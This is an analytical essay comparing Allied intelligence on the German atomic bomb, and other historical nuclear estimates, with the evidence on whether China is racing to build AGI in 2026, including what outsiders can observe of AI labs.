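The best-known underestimate concerns the Soviet atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, at the end of the Second World War US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves said it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman said it would never happen. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Belfield writes that the US estimate was a decade, but the agencies' date was only about four years late. Groves, who had run a crash program against a German bomb that did not exist, was about sixteen years late.

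Houghton wrote a book about why American atomic intelligence did better against Germany than against the Soviet Union. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the main difference was that Groves controlled all the intelligence work against Germany, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was less centralized. Houghton calls the effort against Germany "immensely successful". That seems generous, since it did not settle the question of a German bomb until late 1944, when the United States had already spent most of the money for its own.

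The Soviet test shocked Washington into a second crash program, for the hydrogen bomb, over the objections of several leading scientists. Underestimating the Soviet program had not prevented an arms race, and it may have made the American reaction sharper.

US intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War of 1991 and overestimated its weapons programs before the invasion of 2003. After the Gulf War, international inspectors found a much larger nuclear weapons program than Western agencies had known about. Part of it used magnetic separators like those at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, a method that analysts had thought too old-fashioned to look for. The inspectors then dismantled the program. In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.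 Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Because analysts had missed so much before 1991, they were probably less willing to take a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no such weapons or programs.

### Attempts to count

These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they cannot show how often such estimates are wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, so nobody can tell whether the agencies' critics are generalizing from a handful of failures. Single cases are also hard to grade. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky,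 and one can tell only by looking at many such predictions together.

A few researchers have done this for nuclear weapons:

- *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers close to 200 US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, apparently because the agencies learned from their early failures.
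- Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear programs. American and British analysts were right well over 90 percent of the time. When they and their East and West German counterparts erred, they usually thought a program was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s such underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, and Bollfrass calls Iraq in 2003 a major exception.
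- Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. The weapons spread more slowly than most experts expected.

Bollfrass and Yusuf mostly counted different things. Yusuf looked at predictions of how far the bomb would spread, and Bollfrass at judgments of how far particular programs had got. Their findings seem to conflict, but both can be right if forecasters expected too many countries to seek a bomb and analysts underrated the progress of those that did. The fear of a German bomb was the kind of mistake Yusuf describes, because it began with a wrong guess about whether a capable country would try to build one. The surprise at the first Soviet test in 1949 came from underrating a program's progress, since few people doubted that Stalin wanted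 a bomb.

Nobody seems to have counted how often claims about races in many technologies proved true or false, though a reader asked Belfield for such a count and he said he would like to see one. The nuclear studies are a poor substitute, because most of the countries in them were not racing the United States and professional analysts made many of the judgments. A senator or company executive who says that a rival is ahead may be much less reliable than those analysts.

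A claim that a rival is racing deserves neither automatic belief nor automatic doubt. Someone who believed every such claim after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 would have wrongly believed in the missile gap, and someone who then dismissed every claim because of that mistake would have missed the Soviet buildup a few years later. The famous errors went in both directions, most often where outsiders could see little of the rival, as in the Soviet Union before satellites and Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections tended to go with better estimates. Confident answers in either direction therefore deserve less trust when outsiders can see less of the rival.

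## Judging whether the rival is racing at all

The scientists who feared a German bomb knew that Germany had excellent physicists and some uranium, but they couldn't tell from this whether anyone in Berlin had ordered the factories. The claim that a rival is racing combines three questions: whether it can reach the capability, whether it wants to, and whether it has committed the money, workers and materials. People often answer the third with evidence about the first two, such as impressive research or ambitious speeches. Germany had much of the knowledge and some people who wanted a bomb, but nobody committed an industry to making one.

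### What Germany knew and what it lacked

In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young physicist close to Heisenberg, reported that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could serve as an explosive. Within about a year he had applied for a patent that described using the element in a bomb. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), a study of the Berlin physics institute where both men worked, quotes the application from papers that Soviet forces seized in 1945. German archives got copies only in 2004. In February 1942 Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who managed the project, and his colleagues estimated that an explosion would take between 10 and 100 kilograms of material. That range includes the amount Oak Ridge later had to supply for one bomb.

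Materials were a much bigger problem than ideas. In November 1941 Heisenberg wrote that a working reactor would need 5 to 10 tons each of heavy water and uranium metal. The Leipzig pile that gave good results the next spring held only about 3 percent of the 5 tons of heavy water he had given as the minimum. The Norwegian plant that supplied Germany could not make enough, and Heisenberg did not expect large-scale German production in 1942 without many more workers. Even a working reactor would have been only the first step toward a plutonium bomb.

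So Germany could probably have built a bomb eventually. The army wanted to know whether it could do so before the war ended.

### The army gives up the project

On 5 December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalling, Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge of uranium research, called in the directors of the institutes involved. It wanted to know when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war. According to Walker, this was the first time it had asked about a timetable.

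German Army Ordnance concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons, and it handed the research to the civilian Reich Research Council. Americans worried at the time that Germany was ahead. Army Ordnance was right about Germany but underrated the United States, which had a bomb in time to use against Japan.

Under the new priorities, the army soon drafted Weizsäcker and Paul Harteck, a chemist and one of the project's most important researchers. Their colleagues had to use contacts among senior officers to get the orders cancelled. A government racing for a bomb would hardly have ordered them to the front.

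The scientists then had to persuade officials that the research was worth continuing. In a lecture to political and military leaders on 26 February, Heisenberg described pure uranium-235 as an explosive of "quite unimaginable effect", though very hard to obtain. On 4 June he was more careful with Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, saying only that a reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times more powerful than existing ones. He also told Speer that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

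That claim was largely true, and Speer did support the research. But nobody ordered the plants needed for a bomb. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, reports that the researchers told Speer a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) dates the definitive decisions about the project's future to after this meeting. The reactor was now the main goal.

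Speer wrote in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), that even billions of marks could not have bought the materials and technical workers for a bomb, because air raids had already created an emergency in arms production. He thought Germany might have had one by 1947 at best. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he had suggested that 1945 might have been possible if Germany had given up everything else, including its rockets. He was writing long afterwards and had a reputation to protect, so neither date deserves much weight.

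How Germany used its resources is better evidence. Speer says the army spent 550 million marks on a large rocket from 1937 to 1940. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives a budget of 8 million for the uranium work, so the rocket received nearly 70 times as much. Germany could therefore put enormous sums into an unproven weapon, and it chose the rocket. In the summer of 1943, when Portugal stopped supplying tungsten ore, Speer released about 1,200 tons of uranium to make ammunition cores.

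### Did Hitler decide against it?

The detailed histories do not support the common claim that Hitler himself decided against an atomic bomb. Walker and Kant trace the outcome to Army Ordnance's judgment in the winter of 1941–42 and the meeting with Speer in June 1942, and neither attributes it to an order from Hitler. DW reports that Hitler had trouble understanding the project and cut its support in 1942, but support did not collapse that year. Heisenberg later recalled the spring of 1942 as the first time large funds became available, and reactor experiments went on until 1945.

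Hitler's opinions may still have had some influence. Speer remembered him calling nuclear physics "Jewish physics" and thought this partly explained why Germany had not pursued a bomb. But Speer also believed the economy would have ruled one out even without this prejudice. A more accurate explanation is that the army judged that a bomb could not be built in time, and no one above it ordered an industrial program.

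### What the scientists wanted

Whether the German scientists wanted to build a bomb is much harder to establish. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. After the news of Hiroshima, according to Walker, Weizsäcker claimed that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn immediately said he did not believe that. Erich Bagge told Diebner privately that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for everyone. Heisenberg said the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

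Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* explains that the Farm Hall transcripts, which the British declassified in 1992, did not settle the matter as many people had hoped. Kant thinks the scientists differed among themselves, and that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were among the less interested in a bomb, mainly because technical and military problems bored them. A separate group, backed by the postal ministry, at times had some ambition to build a bomb but achieved little.

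Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted, even with secret recordings of the people involved, so an analyst has little hope of being certain about a current rival's intentions. But Germany drafted scientists into the military and used uranium in ammunition, which is enough to show that it was not racing, whatever he wanted.

In 1941 Americans had no such evidence. That April the physicist Rudolf Ladenburg, an émigré in the United States, passed on a message from a colleague who had just arrived from Berlin. According to the message, a large number of German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who was trying to slow the work down, but the Americans should hurry. Two weeks later Szilard wrote to another physicist about the large number of Germans at work. Walker finds no sign in the records that Heisenberg delayed anything. The message contained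 nothing about factories, and the "large number" was small by American standards. Kant puts the whole project at not many more than 70 to 100 scientists.

### What China's government says it wants

China is in a much better position to reach AGI than Germany was to build a bomb. Chinese companies already have strong models that are improving fast, whereas Germany never had a working reactor. China's main shortage is advanced chips, which US export controls have restricted since 2022. It is harder to judge what the Chinese government wants and what it has paid for.

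China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread the technology through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, does mention something like AGI. It commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national priority, and the Chinese term can simply mean general-purpose AI. Transformer adds that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

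Transformer's article is an argument as well as a report. It draws on a paper that its author helped write, about how American companies have promoted the idea of a race. Still, official statements from the autumn of 2026 fit its account of Chinese policy:

- In late October, People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) repeated the Five-Year Plan's call for full implementation of the initiative.
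- On 3 November the planning commission announced that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, and promised to take AI+ further, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026).
- Three days later, Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) considered how the state-owned companies under central control could take advantage of AI by 2030.

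These boasts and plans are about using AI, which is a race only in the loose sense. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

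The absence of the term "AGI" is weaker evidence than it may seem. At Heisenberg's institute, the word "bomb" almost disappeared from official papers after August 1941, and his report that November did not mention explosives, although everyone there knew what a reactor could lead to. Chinese officials could also have reasons for leaving AGI out of a public document. But they would find it harder to mobilize ministries, provinces and state companies behind AGI without including it in the plans that guide spending, so the omission is some evidence against a crash program, though it is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately hope for.

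Some official statements do suggest that China is racing. Around the end of September 2026, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, outlined a national effort on AI, advanced chips and other technologies, partly for national security. ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026) lists "intelligent AI scientist platforms" among the effort's priorities. AI that can do research is a serious ambition, because many people expect superintelligence to come from AI systems that improve AI. But the same list includes nuclear fusion, deep-sea exploration and crop breeding, whereas a crash program takes resources from other projects to speed up one.

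China also has prominent scientists who work on AGI. Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national political advisory body, and People's Daily Online had him host a program about AI+. But Transformer reports that he doubts scaling up language models will lead to AGI, and that he thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If Beijing backed that approach, its AGI program might resemble a robotics program more than an American AI company. Analysts looking for giant data centers could overlook it, much as earlier analysts overlooked Iraq's old-fashioned magnetic separators.

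### What China has paid for

A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably pool its best chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. Transformer found no concerted move in China to do this, which it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at scale. China has a lot of computing power, with AI capacity reaching 2,185 exaflops (one exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second) at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). But this national total does not show how much any one developer can use to train a model.

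Chinese companies have not pooled their chips, which is good evidence against a state program. It does little to rule out a race between companies, since the American companies trying to build AGI have not pooled their chips either.

Chinese companies also seem to have much less money. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers whose leaders talk about AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers while Chinese developers emphasize efficiency, adoption and physical machines. The overall gap is probably real, but the Zhipu example favors that conclusion, because comparing startups leaves out what Alibaba, a far richer company, can spend.

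The biggest Chinese commitment is the more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips that the US–China Commission reported. A good supply of Chinese chips would remove the country's main handicap in a race to AGI. But chips also go into phones, cars and weapons, and any government that feared losing its foreign suppliers would have reason to pay for its own. Chip smuggling is similarly ambiguous, because a company that wants to serve more customers needs advanced chips just as much as one trying to build AGI.

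The most useful figure would be Chinese state spending on AGI research in particular. None of these numbers gives it, and this is the weakest part of the case that China is not racing. A low total would be strong evidence for that case, but a few company budgets and a national count of computing power are no substitute for that total.

### Companies that want AGI

The best evidence for a race comes from the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, according to Transformer. In October 2025 NBC News ran a headline that China was starting to talk about AI superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that story as a contrast to their own view that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United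 States. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

An executive's talk of superintelligence, like Weizsäcker's patent application, shows that a capable person understands the goal and may want to reach it. Executives also have investors and recruits to impress, so their statements need checking against what their companies build and buy.

Not everyone accepts that China is holding back. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because leadership in models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. If he is right, China has a strong reason to race, but that doesn't show it has decided to. Germany had an excellent reason to want an atomic bomb in 1942, yet it did not commit to a full-scale effort to build one.

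On the public evidence of late 2026, China probably has no state crash program for AGI, although several Chinese companies say they want to build it. That evidence is good enough to reject the flat statement that Beijing is racing for AGI, but not to rule out a secret program or one that starts soon.

### If the state is not racing now

People who worry about Chinese AGI can accept all of this and still make two replies. The first is that companies can race without the state. Germany was out of the race for the bomb once its army withdrew, but AI companies can train a frontier model without a government program. If DeepSeek or Alibaba reached AGI first, Chinese officials could take control of the technology afterwards, even if Beijing had never planned to build it.

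This is a good reason to pay attention to Chinese companies, but a weaker argument for an American crash program. A company has to raise its own money and get its own chips. A government that had put a whole country's resources behind AGI would be a much larger opponent, but the claim that China's government has done so still needs its own evidence.

The other reply is that a country that is only following closely may start to race later, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Walker finds it difficult to imagine a Soviet effort comparable to the Manhattan Project if the Americans had not built the bomb and used it on Japan. An American official could have correctly reported in 1943 that Moscow had no program on that scale, but would have been wrong to assume that it would never start one, because the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after Hiroshima.

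Rendall and colleagues accept that China may come to feel it has to race, especially if the belief in a race takes hold. This complicates the case for an American crash program as a precaution, because the program could itself persuade Beijing to start its own. A dramatic advance by an American company might also have that effect, whatever Washington did.

China's reasons for its present course could also change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese developers, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their strengths are a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data. If she is right, China's strategy depends partly on a chip shortage, which could ease as Chinese factories improve or the United States sells China more chips. Rendall and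 colleagues note that Washington has already allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Army Ordnance had also given up the bomb because it could not have one in time. If its experts had expected a bomb within a year, it might well have decided differently. Germany's shortages got worse as the war went on, so anyone who correctly judged in the summer of 1942 that Germany was not racing would have stayed right until the end of the war. A similar judgment about China may not hold for as long, so anyone who relies on it should check it again whenever China's chip supply improves.

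## Judging what can be seen of a rival's progress

Outsiders can check whether China has changed course only if they can see some of what its laboratories are doing. The Allies had the same problem with Germany. By the winter of 1943–44, British officials had worked out roughly where the German bomb program stood. The Americans had much of the same evidence but went on fearing a German bomb for most of another year, mainly because they interpreted that evidence differently.

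### Estimates made from almost nothing

In 1942 American scientists knew little about the German project, so they estimated its progress from their own. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes an estimate that the chemist Harold Urey sent to Bush that June. Urey thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans, and he assumed they had a one-year head start. Because an American separation plant would take two years to build, he expected a German one by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner also worked from the American schedule and concluded that Germany would by then have enough material for at least one bomb.

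In December Bush told the secretary of war and other leaders that "almost no real information is available". He still thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, the same guess as in June. Half a year of intelligence work had neither confirmed nor weakened it.

Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the mistake of assuming that an enemy will do things the way you would. Groves and his staff knew about it, but they worried mostly that Germany had found a shortcut. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American bomb project's scientific head, told Groves's intelligence officer Robert Furman that the Germans might have a way to separate isotopes in a kitchen sink. Groves thought they might make plutonium quickly by forcing Jewish prisoners to work without protection from radiation. Nobody could disprove these ideas, and once analysts allowed for a bomb program without large plants,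 finding none no longer reassured them.

### Physicists and their journals

Some of the best evidence was in libraries. From 1940 the MAUD scientists listed the German physicists who would matter most to a bomb, read German journals obtained through neutral countries, and searched university course lists for those physicists' names.

In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, a physicist who had drawn up such a list recalled that intelligence officers thought it peculiar that he had named Heisenberg. They had no record of Heisenberg leaving the country after he lectured in Cambridge in 1939. The physicist was horrified and started doing his own intelligence work. Every semester a German journal printed the physics lectures at each university, and he thought these listings were hard to fake because people in the town would notice if a professor wasn't teaching. The listings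 showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places.

The fact that German scientists were still teaching was good evidence against a crash program, which would have taken many of them away from their classes. It did not rule out smaller-scale research, which several of them were doing.

The Americans drew very different conclusions from the same kind of journals. They found articles by prominent Germans on atomic physics and isotope separation, which American censors would have stopped. According to Houghton, they concluded that the Nazis had allowed the articles to make the Allies think Germany had lost interest. They also knew a good deal about German rockets, because people on the ground could watch the test flights and send word to Britain. The Americans heard far less about uranium, and took the difference to mean that Germany was guarding the bomb even more closely.

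Open articles and a lack of reports could not both be signs of a secret bomb. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of a German race at 50 percent. The analyst thinks Germany would let such articles appear one time in five if it were racing, as a trick, and four times in five if it were not. Seeing the articles should then lower the analyst's estimate to 20 percent. An American who thought deception more likely could have argued for a smaller drop, but had no good reason to leave the estimate unchanged.

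### Uranium, heavy water and electricity

Heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor, was one of the most worrying signs. The New York Review of Books notes that nobody could think of a use for the German stocks other than starting a chain reaction in uranium. The Allies were therefore right to think Germany was working on reactors, and they attacked the supply from Norway several times in 1943 and 1944.

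The quantity of heavy water should have been more reassuring. Houghton puts the Norwegian plant's output at about 120 kilograms a month. At that rate Germany would have needed about three and a half years to collect five tons, the minimum Heisenberg thought a working reactor needed. The Allies did not have Heisenberg's figure, but their own physicists could make a similar calculation.

Germany's uranium supply was harder to interpret. The British learned in 1940 that Germany had captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide, in Belgium. In September 1944 an official of the mining company Union Minière told the Americans that before the war Germany had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month, but that it had taken more than 1,000 tons since the occupation began. That looked like enough for a huge program, but Germany's physicists used far less than Germany had taken. In April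 1945 American troops found about 1,100 tons of ore still in a salt mine near Stassfurt.

Bush tried to find a German bomb factory through its electricity supply, a sensible idea given how much power Oak Ridge would later need. He had given up by September 1942 because Germany seemed to have plenty of power and could have run such a plant from the existing grid without building a conspicuous new power station.

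Air reconnaissance was more useful for checking particular places. From January 1944 Horace Calvert ran the Manhattan Project's intelligence office in London. His staff used aerial photographs taken on successive days to measure the piles of ore outside the Joachimsthal mine in occupied Czechoslovakia. They knew the usual grade of the ore, so they could estimate how much uranium the mine was producing. They also listed laboratories, metal refineries, pump makers and power plants, and crossed each one off only after showing that it was not doing atomic work.

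Cooling water might also reveal a large reactor. In September 1943 Oppenheimer suggested testing rivers for radioactivity a few miles downstream of any suspicious plant, which at the time would have required agents inside Germany. In the autumn of 1944 American intelligence officers bottled water from the Rhine, and laboratories in the United States found no trace of a reactor in it. The test could not have revealed a reactor on another river or any enrichment plant.

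### Agents and hearsay

There were many reports, but scientific news was badly distorted as it passed from person to person. In June 1942 Szilard warned that Germany might already have achieved a chain reaction, though it never did. A German physicist had told his son, who told a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, who told Szilard.

A first-hand witness could mislead too. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had talked with Heisenberg in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and he described the meeting to Furman in December 1943. The two men later gave conflicting accounts of it, but Bohr wrote that he had left with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If he told Furman the same, as Houghton assumes, the Americans had an alarming report from one of the world's most respected physicists, but it was based on information more than two years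 old. German Army Ordnance had begun to reconsider the project less than three months after the meeting.

Britain may have had a much better source in Paul Rosbaud, a well-connected Berlin science editor. Kramish, in *Rosbaud*, calls him Britain's most valuable agent in place, and Kramish's book about him says he kept British intelligence informed about the uranium project and reported Germany's decision to give up on a bomb. But *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, describes these revelations as thinly documented and notes that Rosbaud's name hardly appears anywhere else.

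Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) presents Peter Watson's stronger claim that Britain knew enough by the summer of 1942 to have prevented the atomic age by telling the Americans. Part of the evidence was a report from a senior Norwegian at the heavy-water plant that the shipments were going to just two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. This suggested that Germany was still experimenting, since a full-scale reactor would have needed all the heavy water in one place.

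The report was a good clue, but it probably could not have stopped the American program. Enriching uranium does not require heavy water, so the two addresses could not rule out a separation plant somewhere else. Roosevelt had also agreed on 17 June to move the American project from experiments to production. An official in Washington who heard about the addresses that summer could reasonably have asked what Germany might do next.

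### The British answer and the American reply

In the winter of 1943–44, British officials concluded that Germany had no large program, only small-scale academic research, much of which was appearing in German journals. They knew that Germany had the physicists and the materials, but after years of looking they had found no evidence that it was using them in the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required.

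The Americans would not rely on the British evidence. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they assumed, unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, that Germany's best scientists and engineers were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry behind them. The British had failed to find a factory, but that was not positive knowledge that there was none, and the Allies could not search Germany in 1944.

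The refusal was partly reasonable, because a mistake could have led to the destruction of a city and checking took few people. Even at the end of the war in Europe, the mission sent to check had only 114 members. But officials could have sent the mission and still accepted that a German bomb had become much less likely. Instead, they required proof that Germany was not building one, and so left their estimate almost unchanged until Allied soldiers could enter the laboratories.

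### What the Alsos mission found

Groves, who was also in charge of building the American bomb, set up the mission, code-named Alsos, in the autumn of 1943 to follow the advancing armies and question scientists. Boris Pash, an army security officer, commanded it, and Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, later became its scientific chief. Goudsmit knew many of the German scientists personally and had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so the Germans would have learned little by capturing him.

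The mission's first members reached Italy in December 1943 and found hardly anyone who knew about German research. A professor in Naples said the Germans had told him several times that only weapons already in hand at the start of the war would affect its outcome, which was close to Army Ordnance's reasoning. A Belgian physicist did not think the Germans were working on a bomb. James Fisk, one of the mission's scientists, gave these reports little weight because the Belgian relied on gossip and the Italians had no close contact with German work. He was right that they were poor witnesses, but they were roughly right on the main point.

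In Paris in August 1944, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the mission that Germany had made little progress. German scientists had worked in his laboratory during the occupation, but Goudsmit thought Joliot-Curie knew nothing of what was going on inside Germany.

Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November, the day the Germans abandoned it. The physicists on his list were not at home. The next day he went to the city's hospital and demanded to see the atomic laboratory. He was bluffing, as he did not know there was one. The director led him to a separate wing, where several of the physicists were hiding in medical clothing. They refused to say anything useful about the German project.

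Goudsmit found the answer in their letters and memos. These were not even secret, and most were the usual gossip between colleagues, but a physicist could learn a great deal from them. As late as August 1944 the Germans had not settled on a reactor design, achieved a chain reaction or separated a useful amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit judged that they were about as far along as the Americans had been in 1940. A letterhead gave the address and telephone number of Heisenberg's laboratory, which had moved to the village of Hechingen. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates Goudsmit's conclusion to November, but according to Houghton he did not arrive in Strasbourg until 3 December.

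Bush, who was in France, accepted the findings. General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked him whether the army should speed up its attack, at the cost of heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. Bush said there was no need, because there would be no German bomb. Good intelligence about the rival may therefore have saved many soldiers' lives, though it did not slow work on the American bomb.

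Some doubt remained. On 18 December Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher turned spy, went to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. He had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture was on a different branch of physics. At dinner afterwards Heisenberg remarked that Germany had almost certainly lost the war, and Berg did not shoot him.

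Groves waited even longer, until about two weeks before the war in Europe ended, to rule out a German atomic bomb completely. In April 1945, after his men found the ore at Stassfurt, he wrote that as long as it had stayed hidden "we could not be sure".

### What silence can mean

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that there was a secret bomb project from a lack of published research. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through American and British journals for reactions to their work. He found none, and almost nothing else on fission. The physicists who had been publishing on it two years earlier all seemed to have stopped. Flyorov concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

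He was right, but it is hard to say how much his letter mattered. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the bomb in 1941, and Stalin approved only a small program at first.

German physicists could have noticed the same gap. In 1942 Heisenberg told Speer that American laboratories were working on the problem. Yet most of the scientists held at Farm Hall found the news of Hiroshima hard to believe. In the transcript quoted in *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Heisenberg asks whether anyone had used the word "uranium". When he is told that nobody had, he decides that the weapon has nothing to do with atoms and suggests that some American dilettante has fooled the authorities.

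Flyorov had strong evidence because many people had been publishing on fission and then stopped at about the same time. The Americans had no such evidence about Germany, where physicists went on publishing. The Americans had few reports from spies there, but spying in a police state was extremely dangerous, so they would probably have received few reports whether or not Germany had a bomb program.

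The same distinction is useful for AI. *Are you really in a race?* recommends watching for top researchers who "go dark", but an AI researcher may stop publishing just because a company has hired them and wants to protect its methods, so one person's silence is weak evidence. If well-known researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all stopped publishing within a few months, and some of them turned up at one state institute, that would be much closer to what Flyorov saw.

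### What outsiders can see of AI

The table pairs the main signs of German progress in 1943 with the closest equivalents for AI.

| Germany in 1943 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Journals and lecture lists showed what physicists published and where they taught. | Papers show ideas and results, but often leave out how a company trained its best model. |
| The Allies had no German reactor or bomb to examine. | Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and customers can test many others. |
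| Rocket flights were visible from the ground. A uranium experiment was not. | Companies advertise new products and benchmark scores. |
| Shipments of uranium and heavy water showed what Germany had, though not what it would do with it. | Chip sales show roughly how much computing power a country can buy. Smuggling makes the count less certain. |
| Air photographs showed mines and factories, if analysts knew where to look. | Satellite images show data centers, but not what the chips inside are doing. |
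| Allied officers tried to trace a few dozen physicists. | Job advertisements, online profiles and lists of authors show who works where. |

The biggest improvement since the 1940s is in testing. Nobody outside Germany could measure how good its reactor research was, but an American laboratory can run a Chinese open-weight model on questions that its developer has never seen. A company that releases its weights therefore can't easily bluff about its model the way Khrushchev could about missiles that nobody could inspect.

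Testing a released model shows the minimum its developer can do. The company may have a better model that it has not released, and the released one may do more with good tools or extra computing time than the first testers discover. The weights also do not show how much the training cost, what data went into it or how many attempts failed first. To estimate how soon the next model will come, an outsider needs this information as much as test results.

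A company that serves millions of people quickly and at low prices must have a lot of chips or use them efficiently, though it can also sell at a loss for a while. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, make it easy to compare models, but developers can raise their scores by training on similar questions, reporting only their best attempts or entering a special version of a model. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high place in a popular ranking based on users' votes. It had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, and released a different version to the public. Testing models on questions that developers have not seen is a good defense against inflated scores.

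Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium and heavy water. Company accounts and trade records give an idea of how many a country has bought, and the total limits how many large models its developers can train at once. But a stockpile is easy to misread, as the ore at Stassfurt shows. A model's quality also depends on algorithms, because better ones get more out of the same chips. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers "effective compute", which counts both, but improvements in algorithms are much harder to see from outside than shipments of chips. A count of imports into China would also miss any chips that a Chinese company rents in another country.

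Satellites can photograph a large data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can use the images to estimate how much electricity the site uses and roughly how many chips it could hold. Bush had no such starting point in 1942, when he was searching a large power grid for a factory that might not exist. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and satellite photographs don't show which. Facts such as who owns the site and how its chips are connected would help analysts more than sharper photographs.

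A company that recruits many chip designers or robotics engineers probably plans to build chips or robots, and people who change jobs take knowledge with them. As with the German lecture lists, the pattern across many people is more informative than one famous name. A secret project could hide its staff, but it would have trouble hiding the departure of hundreds of specialists from their previous employers.

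### Hidden progress and faked progress

The most serious gap in what outsiders can see is inside the companies, where a developer can use a strong model for months before the public hears of it, including to help build the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that dangerous abilities can appear during training or internal use, sometimes unexpectedly, before there is a product to test. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to tell the government about plans to train models using more than a certain amount of computing, but the government dropped that requirement in January 2025. A foreign analyst has even less chance of learning about an unreleased model.

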